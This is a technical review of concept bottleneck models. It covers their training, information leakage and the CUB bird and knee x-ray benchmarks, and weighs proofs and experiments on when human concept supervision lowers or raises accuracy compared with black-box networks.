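# When concept supervision makes bottleneck models more accurate than black-box networks

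## What concept bottleneck models are and what they are compared with

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a list of properties that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing in a photograph or the presence of a bone spur in an x-ray. It then computes its answer from those estimates alone. Many developers assume that this restriction always makes a network less accurate than one free to use anything in the image. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as treating interpretability as "a tax on capability", where developers train an opaque system first and then try to explain it. When a bottleneck model is at least as accurate as an opaque one, people can read and correct its intermediate steps without giving up accuracy.

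Researchers used this idea before it was called a concept bottleneck. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) tested whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 classifiers for describable traits, such as glasses, grey hair and a receding hairline, ran them on both faces and passed the two lists of scores to a final classifier. This cut the best previous error rate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test set of real-world photographs, by about 24 percent. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) used 85 attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which they had no training photographs, only descriptions in terms of those attributes.

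End-to-end neural networks, which go straight from pixels to answer, soon outperformed both methods. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trace the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and concepts to that result. They also gave the design its current name and described a simple way to build it from almost any modern network, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept's label. Many later versions use models trained on paired images and text instead of human concept labels (*CHOQOLATE*, 2026). The debate over accuracy mainly concerns the older, supervised kind, because the question is what human labels contribute. Concept supervision means training with concept labels in addition to task labels, with or without a bottleneck.

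### The architecture and its training

Each training example contains an input *x*, a list *c* of *k* concept values, and a task label *y*, such as the species. A network *g* maps the input to *k* estimated concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a second network *f* maps those to the prediction, ŷ = f(g(x)). Usually *g* is large and *f* is small. At test time the model needs only the input, since it estimates the concepts itself.

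Koh and colleagues compare three ways of fitting the two parts. Let $L_Y$ measure the error on the task label and $L_{C_j}$ the error on the *j*-th concept, and let *i* run over the training examples. Independent training fits each part to true labels, with no contact between them:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\,y^{(i)}\big),\qquad \hat g=\arg\min_g\sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)$$

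The weakness is a mismatch. During training *f* sees only correct concepts, and at test time it receives the estimates of *g*, mistakes included. Sequential training removes the mismatch by fitting *g* exactly as above, freezing it, and then fitting *f* to its output:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)$$

If *g* often confuses two belly colours, *f* can now learn to put little weight on them. Joint training goes further and fits both parts at once, so that the task label also shapes the concept estimates:

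$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\,y^{(i)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\,c_j^{(i)}\big)\Big]$$

The weight λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to a task error. As λ approaches zero, the concept term vanishes and the result is a standard model, a black-box network whose middle layer can hold whatever helps the task. Increasing λ indefinitely gives the concepts complete priority, and the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knee x-rays and 0.01 for birds. The value for birds multiplies a sum over 112 concepts, so the concept errors together still carry roughly the weight of one task error. On the x-rays, which have only ten concepts, a λ of 0.01 left the middle layer poorly aligned with the concepts.

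### One photograph from pixels to species

When a joint model trained on birds is given a picture of a crow on a fence, the software crops the picture to 299 by 299 pixels and feeds it to *g*, an image network called Inception-v3. The network outputs 112 numbers called logits, one per concept. A fixed S-shaped function, the sigmoid, converts each logit into a probability. For example, if the logit for "black wing" is 3 and the logit for "red belly" is −4, the probabilities are about 95 percent and 2 percent.

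The second part, *f*, is a single linear layer. For each of 200 species, it multiplies the 112 logits by 112 learned weights and adds up the results. The species with the highest total is the prediction. If the model predicts a crow, a person can trace this to specific concepts, such as a high value for "black wing" multiplied by a large positive weight. If the model gets the beak wrong, an expert can overwrite that value and rerun *f* without retraining. Replacing an estimated concept with an expert's value is called an intervention.

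The fence can affect the species score only by changing one of the 112 numbers, but this restriction is looser than it sounds.

### Complete concept sets, leakage and side channels

A concept set is complete if it holds all the information in the input that bears on the label, and a strict bottleneck then loses nothing. Formally, *y* is independent of *x* given *c*, so once the concepts are known, the input adds no information about the label. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on these models, points out that when the set is incomplete, the missing information can either stop at the bottleneck, which lowers accuracy, or get through in some unlabelled form.

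Leakage is information beyond the named concepts that the task prediction draws from the concept layer. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute it to the training objective, which rewards each unit for predicting its concept but doesn't stop it from carrying other information. For example, logits of 2.9 and 3.1 both mean "black wing", but joint training can make the small difference stand for something else, such as the presence of a fence. In the extreme case, they note, one unit could encode the entire input and still meet the objective's requirement. Models with a "hard" concept layer prevent most of this leakage by rounding each estimate to yes or no before the final step, whereas "soft" models pass on the raw numbers.

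Hard and soft bottleneck models can differ enormously in accuracy. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested both on PartImageNet, a dataset with 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them object parts. A classifier given the true yes-or-no concepts reached about 12 percent accuracy, so the concepts alone cannot support much more. Hard models reached 9 to 10 percent. Soft models reached 71 to 75 percent, close to the 77 percent of a black-box network, and estimated the concepts almost perfectly. Most of their class accuracy must have come from leakage. Matching or beating a black box is therefore not enough to show that a soft model's accuracy comes from the named concepts.

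Some designers deliberately add a side channel, which is any path by which information reaches the task prediction without passing through the named concepts, such as a few extra unlabelled units beside the concept layer. A side channel can make up for an incomplete concept set, but *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything a person can read. Correcting a concept also becomes less reliable, because the side channel may carry its own version of the same property.

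### The bird and knee datasets

Two datasets recur throughout the literature. One is CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) introduced in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, collected from Flickr, with about 60 for most species. Crowd workers marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, which fall into 28 groups such as belly colour, which has 15 options.

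The attribute labels were too noisy to use directly. Each came from a single worker with no birding expertise, and one worker might call a belly red and another call it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". They then kept only the attributes that hold for at least ten species, which left 112. This is still common practice. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same 112 concepts, with 4,794 photographs for training (about 24 per species), 1,200 for validation and 5,794 for testing.

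Because of the vote, all photographs of a species carry identical concept labels, even where a branch hides the wing or the female looks different from the male. Once the species is known, the labels provide no further information about the individual picture. Any benefit from concept supervision on CUB therefore has to come from the table the labels form, which records which of the 200 species share which of the 112 concepts.

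Caltech, which hosts the data, also warns that some CUB images appear in ImageNet, which researchers commonly use to pretrain image networks. A pretrained network may therefore have been trained on some of the test images. Koh and colleagues start both the standard and the bottleneck models from ImageNet weights, so the overlap probably inflates the accuracy of both more than it changes the difference between them.

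The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study that followed 4,796 people, aged 45 to 79 at enrollment, through repeated clinic visits. Those figures are from *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, an overview by NIAMS, the US government's arthritis institute. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 observations from 4,172 of these patients, each of one knee at one visit, and never put the same patient's x-rays in both the training and test data. The task is to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity on a scale from 0 to 4.

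Radiologists also scored 18 more specific features, but they scored most of these only for patients who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. Because of these zeros, most grade 0 knees cannot be distinguished from grade 1 knees by their concepts, so the researchers merged the two grades, which left a four-level scale from 0 to 3. They also dropped eight features that were absent from at least 95 percent of the training x-rays, because they found that these features made the bottleneck models less accurate. The ten remaining concepts are bone spurs and hardened bone on the thigh bone and on the shin bone, and narrowing of the joint space, each scored separately for the inner and outer sides of the knee.

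OAI suits a bottleneck model well because radiologists use these features to assign the grade, and merging grades removed a distinction that the concepts could not express. The concept labels also describe individual knees, so two knees of the same grade can have different labels, whereas CUB images of the same species all share the same labels.

### What it means to outperform a black box

Experimenters measure error on the bird task as the share of wrong answers, and on the knee task as the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the predicted and true grades on a scale from 0 to 3. Theorists often prefer excess error, which is how much a model's error exceeds that of the best possible predictor because the model learned from limited data. Excess error matters most when training sets are small.

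Test data may also differ from training data, which is called distribution shift. A common cause of errors under distribution shift is a spurious correlation, a link between an incidental feature and the label that holds in training but not at test time. For example, if every crow in the training images sits on a fence, a network can learn to identify crows by the fence. Average accuracy over all test cases can hide such a failure, so some studies report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

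"Outperforms a black box" can mean three things, depending on what the black box lacks. Most often the comparison is with a standard model, which trains on the same images and task labels but gets no concept labels. Koh and colleagues give it the same architecture as the bottleneck model, including the narrow layer of *k* units, and remove only the concept loss. (Removing the narrow layer as well made no significant difference.) This may be the comparison that matters to a hospital choosing between two finished systems, but it is ambiguous evidence about bottlenecks. The bottleneck model had ten extra labels for every x-ray and also had to predict the answer from its concept predictions, and either difference could explain its higher accuracy.

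Comparison with a multitask model separates the effect of the concept labels from the effect of the bottleneck. A multitask model trains on the same concept labels and predicts both the concepts and the task label, but its task prediction does not have to pass through the concepts. Any advantage a bottleneck model has over it therefore cannot come from the labels. On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck model's advantage over the multitask model is less than half its advantage over the standard model.

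In the remaining comparison, an expert corrects some of the bottleneck model's concepts at test time, while the black box gets no help. The bottleneck model therefore has information about the test case that the black box lacks. If it wins, that shows it can use the corrections, which is valuable in a clinic, but not which model is more accurate unaided. A multitask model cannot use the corrections directly, because overwriting one of its concept outputs does not change its task prediction. However, *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to feed concept corrections into black boxes already trained without concept labels, using only a small validation set that has them. On chest x-rays, black boxes fine-tuned for this purpose responded to corrections better than concept bottleneck models did.

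## The case that human concepts can only cost accuracy

An unconstrained network can compute anything that a concept bottleneck model can. The reverse doesn't hold, because the unconstrained network can also use features that aren't on the list of concepts, such as a feather pattern. On this view, a bottleneck model can at best match the black box's accuracy. Two short proofs support the view, and experiments that shorten the list of concepts show how much accuracy can be lost.

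### Two short proofs

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that the unconstrained network can represent, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of functions of the form *f*(*g*(*x*)) that pass through a concept layer. Write *R*(*h*) for the expected task error of a function *h* on cases from the same source as the training data. Every bottleneck model is also a function from input to label, so $\mathcal{B}$ lies inside $\mathcal{F}$, and

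$$\min_{h\in\mathcal{F}} R(h)\;\le\;\min_{h\in\mathcal{B}} R(h)$$

The best bottleneck model is itself a member of $\mathcal{F}$, so the best member of $\mathcal{F}$ cannot have a higher error.

The conclusion also holds when the two models share one architecture and differ only in training, as in the comparison by Koh and colleagues. Standard training minimises the task error *T* alone, while joint training minimises *T* + λ*D*, where *D* is the concept error. No setting of the network has a lower *T* than the one that minimises *T*, so adding the concept term cannot lower the task error.

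Giving the concepts more weight cannot help either. Suppose the best solution at weight λ has errors (*T*₁, *D*₁), and the best solution at a larger weight λ′ has errors (*T*₂, *D*₂). Each is at least as good as the other on its own objective:

$$T_1+\lambda D_1\le T_2+\lambda D_2,\qquad T_2+\lambda' D_2\le T_1+\lambda' D_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives *D*₂ ≤ *D*₁, and the left-hand one then gives *T*₁ ≤ *T*₂. Increasing the weight can therefore improve the concepts but not the answer.

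The other proof uses information and applies to networks of any size or design. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *X*) measures, in bits, how much the input *X* reduces uncertainty about the label *Y*. Let Ĉ = *g*(*X*) be the concept estimates. The information that *X* and Ĉ jointly carry about *Y* splits up in two equivalent ways:

$$I(Y;X)+I(Y;\hat C\mid X)=I(Y;\hat C)+I(Y;X\mid\hat C)$$

The input completely determines the estimates, so they add nothing to it and the term *I*(*Y*; Ĉ | *X*) is zero. Rearranging gives

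$$I(Y;\hat C)=I(Y;X)-I(Y;X\mid\hat C)\;\le\;I(Y;X)$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality, the rule that computation cannot create information about its source. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the rule inside the network, where the concept layer can hold no more information about the input than the layer before it.

The subtracted term, *I*(*Y*; *X* | Ĉ), is exactly the amount of information about the label that is lost. Suppose four species are equally common, so that identifying one takes two bits. If the only concept is "black wing" and it holds for two of the four, a perfect yes-or-no estimate supplies one bit. The other bit is in the photograph but not in the estimate, so the best possible accuracy is 50 percent.

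### What happens when concepts are missing

End-to-end networks overtook the attribute models of 2009, which seems to fit the proofs. But those early models did not use end-to-end networks, and the systems that replaced them both learned their own visual features and dropped the named attributes, so the history cannot isolate the effect of dropping the attributes. According to Koh and colleagues, bottleneck models afterwards remained more popular for few-shot learning, where a system must recognise classes from very few examples.

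Experiments that keep the network fixed and remove concepts are better evidence. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) cut the 112 bird concepts of CUB to 22 by randomly keeping 7 of the 28 attribute groups, including bill shape, wing shape and breast colour. They similarly cut the 85 attributes of AwA2, a dataset of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, to nine: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. Their plain bottleneck was a soft, jointly trained model, so some leakage was possible.

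Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a similar comparison with a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept to yes or no. They also gave the true concept labels to a linear classifier to find out how accurate predictions from the concepts alone can be. All figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Soft bottleneck (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues) | Standard network (same study) | Hard bottleneck (Marcou and colleagues) | Standard network (same study) | Linear classifier on true concepts |
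|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 112 concepts | 71.0 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 100 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 56.5 | 71.4 | 47.9 | 64.8 | 84.9 |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 87.5 | 89.2 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 100 |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 76.3 | 89.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 76.2 |

With the full lists, the bottlenecks score within two points of the standard networks. With the short lists, the soft model trails by 15 points on birds and 13 on animals, and the hard model by 17 and 24. Differences of a few points mean little here, because the standard network in the study by Marcou and colleagues varies by almost four points between the two bird settings, even though it never uses the concepts and its task is the same in both.

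The animal result matches the information argument closely. Even when given the correct values of all nine concepts, the linear classifier reaches only 76 percent accuracy, while the standard network gets 92.5 percent from the pixels. The hard model also ends in a linear layer, so better concept estimates could not close that gap.

The bird result has a different explanation. The true values of the 22 concepts are enough for 85 percent accuracy, well above the standard network, but the hard model reaches only 48 percent, so most of its loss must come from mistakes in estimating the concepts. Such mistakes probably do less harm with the full list of 112 concepts, which has more redundancy than the short one. Many of its concepts overlap, so the others can compensate for a wrong one.

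*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) compared two bottleneck models with the same number of bird concepts. An independently trained model with very little leakage scored 47.6 percent, while a model with a side channel of 500 unlabelled units scored 73.3 percent. Both estimated the concepts about equally well, so the 26-point difference came from the information in the side channel.

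Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept lists are usually incomplete outside benchmarks. Labelling every example is expensive, and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. Systems that generate concepts automatically have not solved the problem, since they still tend to be less accurate than black boxes in their developers' own evaluations.

Even the near-ties with full concept lists may understate how much accuracy bottleneck models lose. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, used the original labels of individual photographs. Classifiers given these labels identified at most 37.5 percent of the birds correctly, while papers commonly report more than 70 percent for bottleneck models.

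The gap is possible because all photographs of a species share the same concept labels in training, so a network can recognise the species from the whole picture and then output that species' concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted the network to small image patches, the species accuracy they could recover from its concept scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. They do not treat 37.5 percent as a strict ceiling, because the original labels are noisy and a network may pick up degrees of evidence that yes-or-no labels miss. Still, some of the accuracy reported for bottleneck models on CUB probably doesn't come from the concepts their scores are supposed to represent.

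### Signals that no one has named

A longer list of concepts helps only if someone knows which concepts to add. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* that in medicine, people often don't know. They divide the relevant content of an image into known concepts *C* and unknown concepts *U*, and point out that a bottleneck model has access only to *C*.

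The main example is acute respiratory failure, where clinicians identify the cause correctly only about 70 percent of the time. Machine learning models have been more accurate, including at other hospitals, which suggests they use findings that clinicians don't rely on. One model learned to associate a "saber-sheath trachea", a windpipe narrowed from side to side, with flare-ups of chronic obstructive lung disease. Most clinicians asked to list the relevant features would name overinflated lungs and miss the trachea, although medical papers had already described the link. In other cases, the signal could be new to medicine.

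Wang and colleagues illustrate the loss of accuracy with a linear model, *Y* = *C* + *U*. If *C* and *U* are correlated, a model that uses only *C* gives *C* the wrong weight, and more data does not correct the error. With equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the fitted weight on *C* is 1 + ρ instead of 1, because it includes part of the effect of *U*. At ρ = 0.5 the weight is 1.5, and three quarters of the variance of *U* remains as error.

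Although 1.5 is the wrong weight for describing the underlying biology, it is the best weight a model with only *C* can use to predict new cases like the training cases. The model loses accuracy because *C* cannot predict part of *U*. If that part is small, a bottleneck loses little accuracy, however badly its weights describe the biology.

They also ran a test on the CUB bird photographs, adding noise in amounts related to each bird's concepts. On test photographs with the same pattern of noise, a bottleneck model was less accurate than a standard network, at 71.6 percent against 75.7. Adding a side channel alongside the concepts, with a penalty for relying on it, raised the bottleneck model's accuracy to 76.0 percent. This is weaker evidence than the clinical example, because the standard network could use the noise itself as a clue to the species.

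### Always a cost, or usually

The claim that concepts always reduce accuracy is much stronger than the claim that they usually do, and few authors make it without a condition. Knab and colleagues write that performance "necessarily degrades compared to unconstrained black-box models", but only when the concepts fail to encode all the information the task requires. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) similarly describes a bottleneck's accuracy as limited by its concepts, and Almudévar and colleagues attribute the limit to the chosen concept set. All three statements concern information missing from the concepts, so they are consistent with a complete set causing no loss of accuracy.

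The weaker claim, that bottleneck models are often less accurate, is common. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) write in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that bottleneck models "often do not match the accuracy of an unrestricted model". *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* also describes the loss as frequent, as do Wang and colleagues.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence for this view. They took networks that others had trained, found a direction in each network's internal representation for every concept, and trained a linear classifier on only the input's position along those directions. This classifier was less accurate than the original network on all six datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, accuracy fell from 70.1 to 52.0 percent with 170 general-purpose concepts. On CUB, it fell only from 61.2 to 58.8 percent.

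On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, relying on eight dermatology concepts lowered the score only slightly, from 0.963 to 0.947, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also describes the result on a second skin dataset as a match, although the score there fell from 0.821 to 0.736.

These experiments nearly match the setup of the subset proof. For four of the six datasets, the original model was a linear classifier on the full representation, so it could compute everything the bottleneck could. The accuracy loss depended heavily on how well the concepts suited the task. On CIFAR-100, replacing the 170 concepts with 527 chosen for its classes raised accuracy from 52.0 to 60.0 percent.

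Other results contradict the claim that human concepts can only reduce accuracy. *AnyBottle* (2026) introduced a method that automatically selects a small set of concepts without human labels. Its bottlenecks matched the black-box network they learned from on most of six datasets, came within two points on two others, and beat it on Flowers-102, a flower-recognition task. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models also beat their standard network on knee x-rays. Since the proofs are valid, such results can occur only where one of the proofs' premises fails.

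### What the proofs take for granted

Both proofs compare the best possible predictors, which a developer could find only with unlimited data and perfect training. This premise fails when the training set is small. Training picks whichever function does well on the sample, and a standard network with a lower error than a bottleneck model on that sample can have a higher error on new cases. The increase in error from the sample to new cases can be smaller for the bottleneck model, and the proofs place no limit on it. Concept labels would be redundant with unlimited data, because the task labels alone would identify the best predictor, but with a few hundred examples they may provide information the network could not otherwise learn.

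The proofs also assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, because the error *R* and the mutual information are both defined over a single distribution. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital where patients with mobility problems are more likely to have their knees x-rayed on a mobile scanner. Traces of the scanner in the image then help to predict severe arthritis, so the best predictor for that hospital will use them. At a hospital that uses its scanners differently, the same predictor may do worse than one that looks only for bone spurs and narrowed joints. The assumption also fails when bird photographs have different backgrounds in the test data than in the training data.

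Finally, the proofs assume that no new information arrives at test time. The term *I*(*Y*; Ĉ | *X*) was zero only because the network computed its concepts from the input. When an expert corrects a concept, the new value comes from outside the network and can add information about the label that the network failed to extract from the pixels, or that the pixels never contained. Marcou and colleagues found that the 22 true bird concepts gave 85 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for the standard network.

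Even after an expert corrects its concepts, a strict bottleneck with a short concept list can still be less accurate than a standard network, because it discards everything else in the photograph. On the animal task, a linear classifier given correct values for nine concepts scored 16 points below the standard network.

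## The case that concepts help when data are few or conditions change

The proofs that concepts can only reduce accuracy leave out the error from learning from a limited sample. A bottleneck rules out some good predictors, but training then searches a smaller set, which can lower a model's total error.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) gives the usual form of this argument. With high probability, a model *h* trained on *N* examples from a class of models $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

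$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathfrak{C}(\mathcal{H})}{N}}\right)$$

Here *R* is the error on new cases, $\hat R$ is the error on the training sample, and $\mathfrak{C}$ measures how flexible the class is. A constraint improves the bound if it shrinks the last term by more than it raises the training error. The paper compares two kinds of bottleneck model, but the inequality applies to both bottlenecks and black boxes. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the error, so a better bound does not guarantee a better model. Calculating the actual gain requires a more specific model of the data.

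### A linear model with concept labels

Koh and colleagues calculated the gain for a case in which every step is a linear regression. The input *X* is a list of *d* numbers, each normally distributed with variance $\sigma_X^2$. The *k* concepts *C* and the target *Y* follow from it:

$$C=XB+\epsilon_1,\qquad Y=Cb+\epsilon_2$$

The matrix *B* holds the weights that turn inputs into concepts, and the vector *b* holds those that turn concepts into the target. The noise $\epsilon_1$, with variance $\sigma_C^2$, is the part of each concept that the inputs do not determine, and $\epsilon_2$, with variance $\sigma_Y^2$, is the part of the target that the concepts do not determine. The vector *b* and the columns of *B* all have length 1, and the columns are perpendicular to each other, which simplifies the algebra.

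The bottleneck is of the independent kind. One regression estimates *B* from inputs and true concepts, another estimates *b* from true concepts and targets, and the model multiplies the two estimates. The standard model regresses *Y* directly on *X*. As the number of training examples *n* grows, the ratio of their excess errors approaches a limit that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}}\;\le\;\frac{k\,\sigma_Y^2+d\,\sigma_C^2}{d\,(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2)}$$

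The bound's terms come from the rule of thumb that a regression estimating *p* weights from *n* examples, with outcome noise of variance *v*, has an excess error of roughly *pv*/*n*. The standard model estimates *d* weights from targets that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about $d(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2)/n$. In the bottleneck, the target noise affects only the regression on *k* concepts and adds at most about $k\sigma_Y^2/n$. The concept noise still affects a regression on all *d* inputs and adds $d\sigma_C^2/n$. Dividing the bottleneck's total by the standard model's gives the bound.

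Since *k* cannot exceed *d* in this model, the ratio is never above 1. It is small when there are few concepts and the target is much noisier than the concepts. Reducing the number of concepts lowers the ratio, but never below $\sigma_C^2/(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_C^2)$.

Real data may not meet the condition on noise. For the knee x-rays, two radiologists read each overall grade and a third settled some disagreements, but a single reader scored eight of the ten concepts. The concept labels could therefore be noisier than the grade.

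### The gain in numbers

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts and 5,000 training examples, with $\sigma_X^2=1$, $\sigma_Y^2=4$ and $\sigma_C^2=1$. Koh and colleagues also derived formulas for finite samples. The standard model's excess error is

$$\frac{d(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2)}{n-d-1}=\frac{1{,}000\times 5}{3{,}999}\approx 1.25$$

The bottleneck's excess error is approximately

$$\frac{k\,\sigma_Y^2}{n-k-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_X^2}+\frac{d\,\sigma_C^2}{n-d-1}\approx 0.004+0.250\approx 0.25$$

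This leaves out a third term, about 0.001 or less, that comes from the product of the two estimation errors. Almost all of the remaining error comes from learning to predict the concepts, because once the concepts are known, ten weights are easy to estimate even from noisy targets.

Swapping the two noise levels removes most of the advantage. The standard model does exactly as well as before, because only the sum of the two variances affects it, but the bottleneck now has to learn from noisy concepts.

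| | Noisy target ($\sigma_Y^2=4$, $\sigma_C^2=1$) | Noisy concepts ($\sigma_Y^2=1$, $\sigma_C^2=4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the best possible predictor | 5 | 5 |
| Excess error, standard model | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Excess error, bottleneck | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Total error, standard model | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Total error, bottleneck | 5.25 | 6.00 |

The best possible predictor has an error of 5 in both columns, and the bottleneck cannot reduce this part of the error. In the favourable case, the bottleneck's total error is therefore only 16 percent lower, although its excess error is 80 percent lower.

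The formulas also show why training set size matters. In the favourable case, the bottleneck's excess error is about a fifth of the standard model's at any sample size above about 1,000. With 1,100 examples, the excess errors are about 10 and 50. With 100,000 examples, they are 0.01 and 0.05, and total error differs by less than 1 percent.

### What the linear model assumes

The input is assumed to affect the target only through *C*, so the concept set is complete. The bottleneck also gets more data. Koh and colleagues fit its two regressions on separate datasets of *n* examples each, one with inputs and concepts and the other with concepts and targets, but fit the standard model on a single dataset of *n* examples.

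If the bottleneck instead had to split 5,000 examples equally between its two regressions, its excess error would be about 0.68 in the favourable case, still well below the standard model's 1.25. With noisy concepts it would be about 2.67, and the standard model would be more accurate.

A developer who has inputs, concepts and targets for the same cases does not need to divide the cases. Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021) analysed this situation for medical records in *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*. Their method predicts an outcome from a patient's first visit, but the training data also include measurements from visits between the first one and the outcome. With one such visit, the method is the same as a linear independent bottleneck. It regresses the later measurements on the first ones, regresses the outcome on the later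 measurements, and multiplies the two sets of coefficients.

When the data are linear with Gaussian noise of equal size in every measurement, this two-stage method is provably never worse on average than direct regression on the same cases. Datasets that lead to identical two-stage estimates give somewhat different direct estimates. The two-stage estimate is the average of those direct estimates, and averaging removes random variation without adding bias.

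The two methods tie if the outcome has no noise, or if the intermediate measurements have no noise and completely determine the first measurements. This agrees with Koh and colleagues' ratio, which equals 1 when $\sigma_Y^2=0$, or when $\sigma_C^2=0$ and there are as many concepts as inputs.

The guarantee fails if either stage has the wrong form. In an example from Karlsson and colleagues, the intermediate value is the square of the (positive) input, and the outcome is the square root of the intermediate value plus noise. The outcome is therefore a linear function of the input, so direct linear regression is correct. A chain of two linear regressions remains biased however much data is used, even though the intermediate value contains everything relevant. More flexible networks can represent such curves, but many bottleneck models for birds end in a single linear layer.

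### When the concept list is incomplete

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, dropped the assumption of completeness. Their theory covers bottlenecks built on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions that represents both as points in one space of *d* dimensions. A concept such as "floppy ears" is a direction in that space. CLIP computes the direction from the words, so nobody has to label images. In this theory, concepts help by specifying which directions matter.

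The label is an exact linear function of the image's position, with true weights ω\* and no noise. The baseline is a linear regression on all *d* dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the baseline uses the shortest one, called the minimum-norm solution. The quantity ε is the squared length of the part of ω\* that lies outside the concept directions, so it measures what the concepts miss. For |C| concepts and data spread equally in all directions, the theorem states

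$$R(\hat f_C)=\left(1-\frac{n(d-|C|)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)R(\hat f_b)+n\left(\frac1d+\frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon$$

where $R(\hat f_b)$ is the baseline's error and $R(\hat f_C)$ that of the concept model. The first term is always smaller than the baseline's error, and it is smallest when there are few concepts. The second is the penalty for missing information. With 1,000 dimensions, the factor that multiplies ε rises from 0.19 at 100 examples to 0.75 at 500 and reaches 1 at 1,000.

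The proof covers a different model from the one the paper describes. A concept bottleneck computes the concept scores and fits a new regression to them. The derivation in the appendix replaces the pseudoinverse of a product of two matrices with the product of their pseudoinverses in reverse order, but the two are not equal in general. The resulting formula gives the error of the baseline's minimum-norm solution after projection onto the concept directions. That model learns from all 1,000 dimensions and then discards whatever the concepts don't cover.

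The difference can be large. The table compares the two for 10 concepts that miss a tenth of the true weights (ω\* has length 1 and ε = 0.1). For normally distributed inputs, the missing part acts as noise, so by ordinary least-squares theory the refitted regression's error is ε(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1).

| Training examples | Baseline | Baseline projected onto concepts (the theorem) | Regression refitted on concept scores |
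|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.830 | 0.111 |
| 500 | 0.500 | 0.328 | 0.102 |
| 900 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

Both concept models are more accurate than the black-box network with few examples and less accurate near 900, so the theorem's qualitative conclusion also holds for a real bottleneck. However, a refitted bottleneck gains much more from a good concept list than the theorem predicts. If ε is zero, the refitted regression makes no errors with 100 examples, while the formula gives 0.811.

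According to the formula, projection increases the error at every sample size if the list of concepts misses more than about half of the squared length of ω\*.

The refitted regression also makes it clearer why a short list of concepts can be more accurate than a long one. With 60 examples, its error is 1.2 times ε for 10 concepts and 6.6 times ε for 50, so the short list is more accurate unless its ε is more than about five times as large. As the number of examples grows, both multipliers approach 1 and the longer list becomes more accurate. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar found this pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, using regressions refitted on concept scores.

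They also define a concept set partly by its usefulness. A property qualifies only if adding it makes the model better than the unconstrained one when the sample is small, and better than a model with the shorter concept list when the sample is large. Concepts therefore help by definition, and only an experiment can establish whether wing colours or bone spurs are concepts for a given network.

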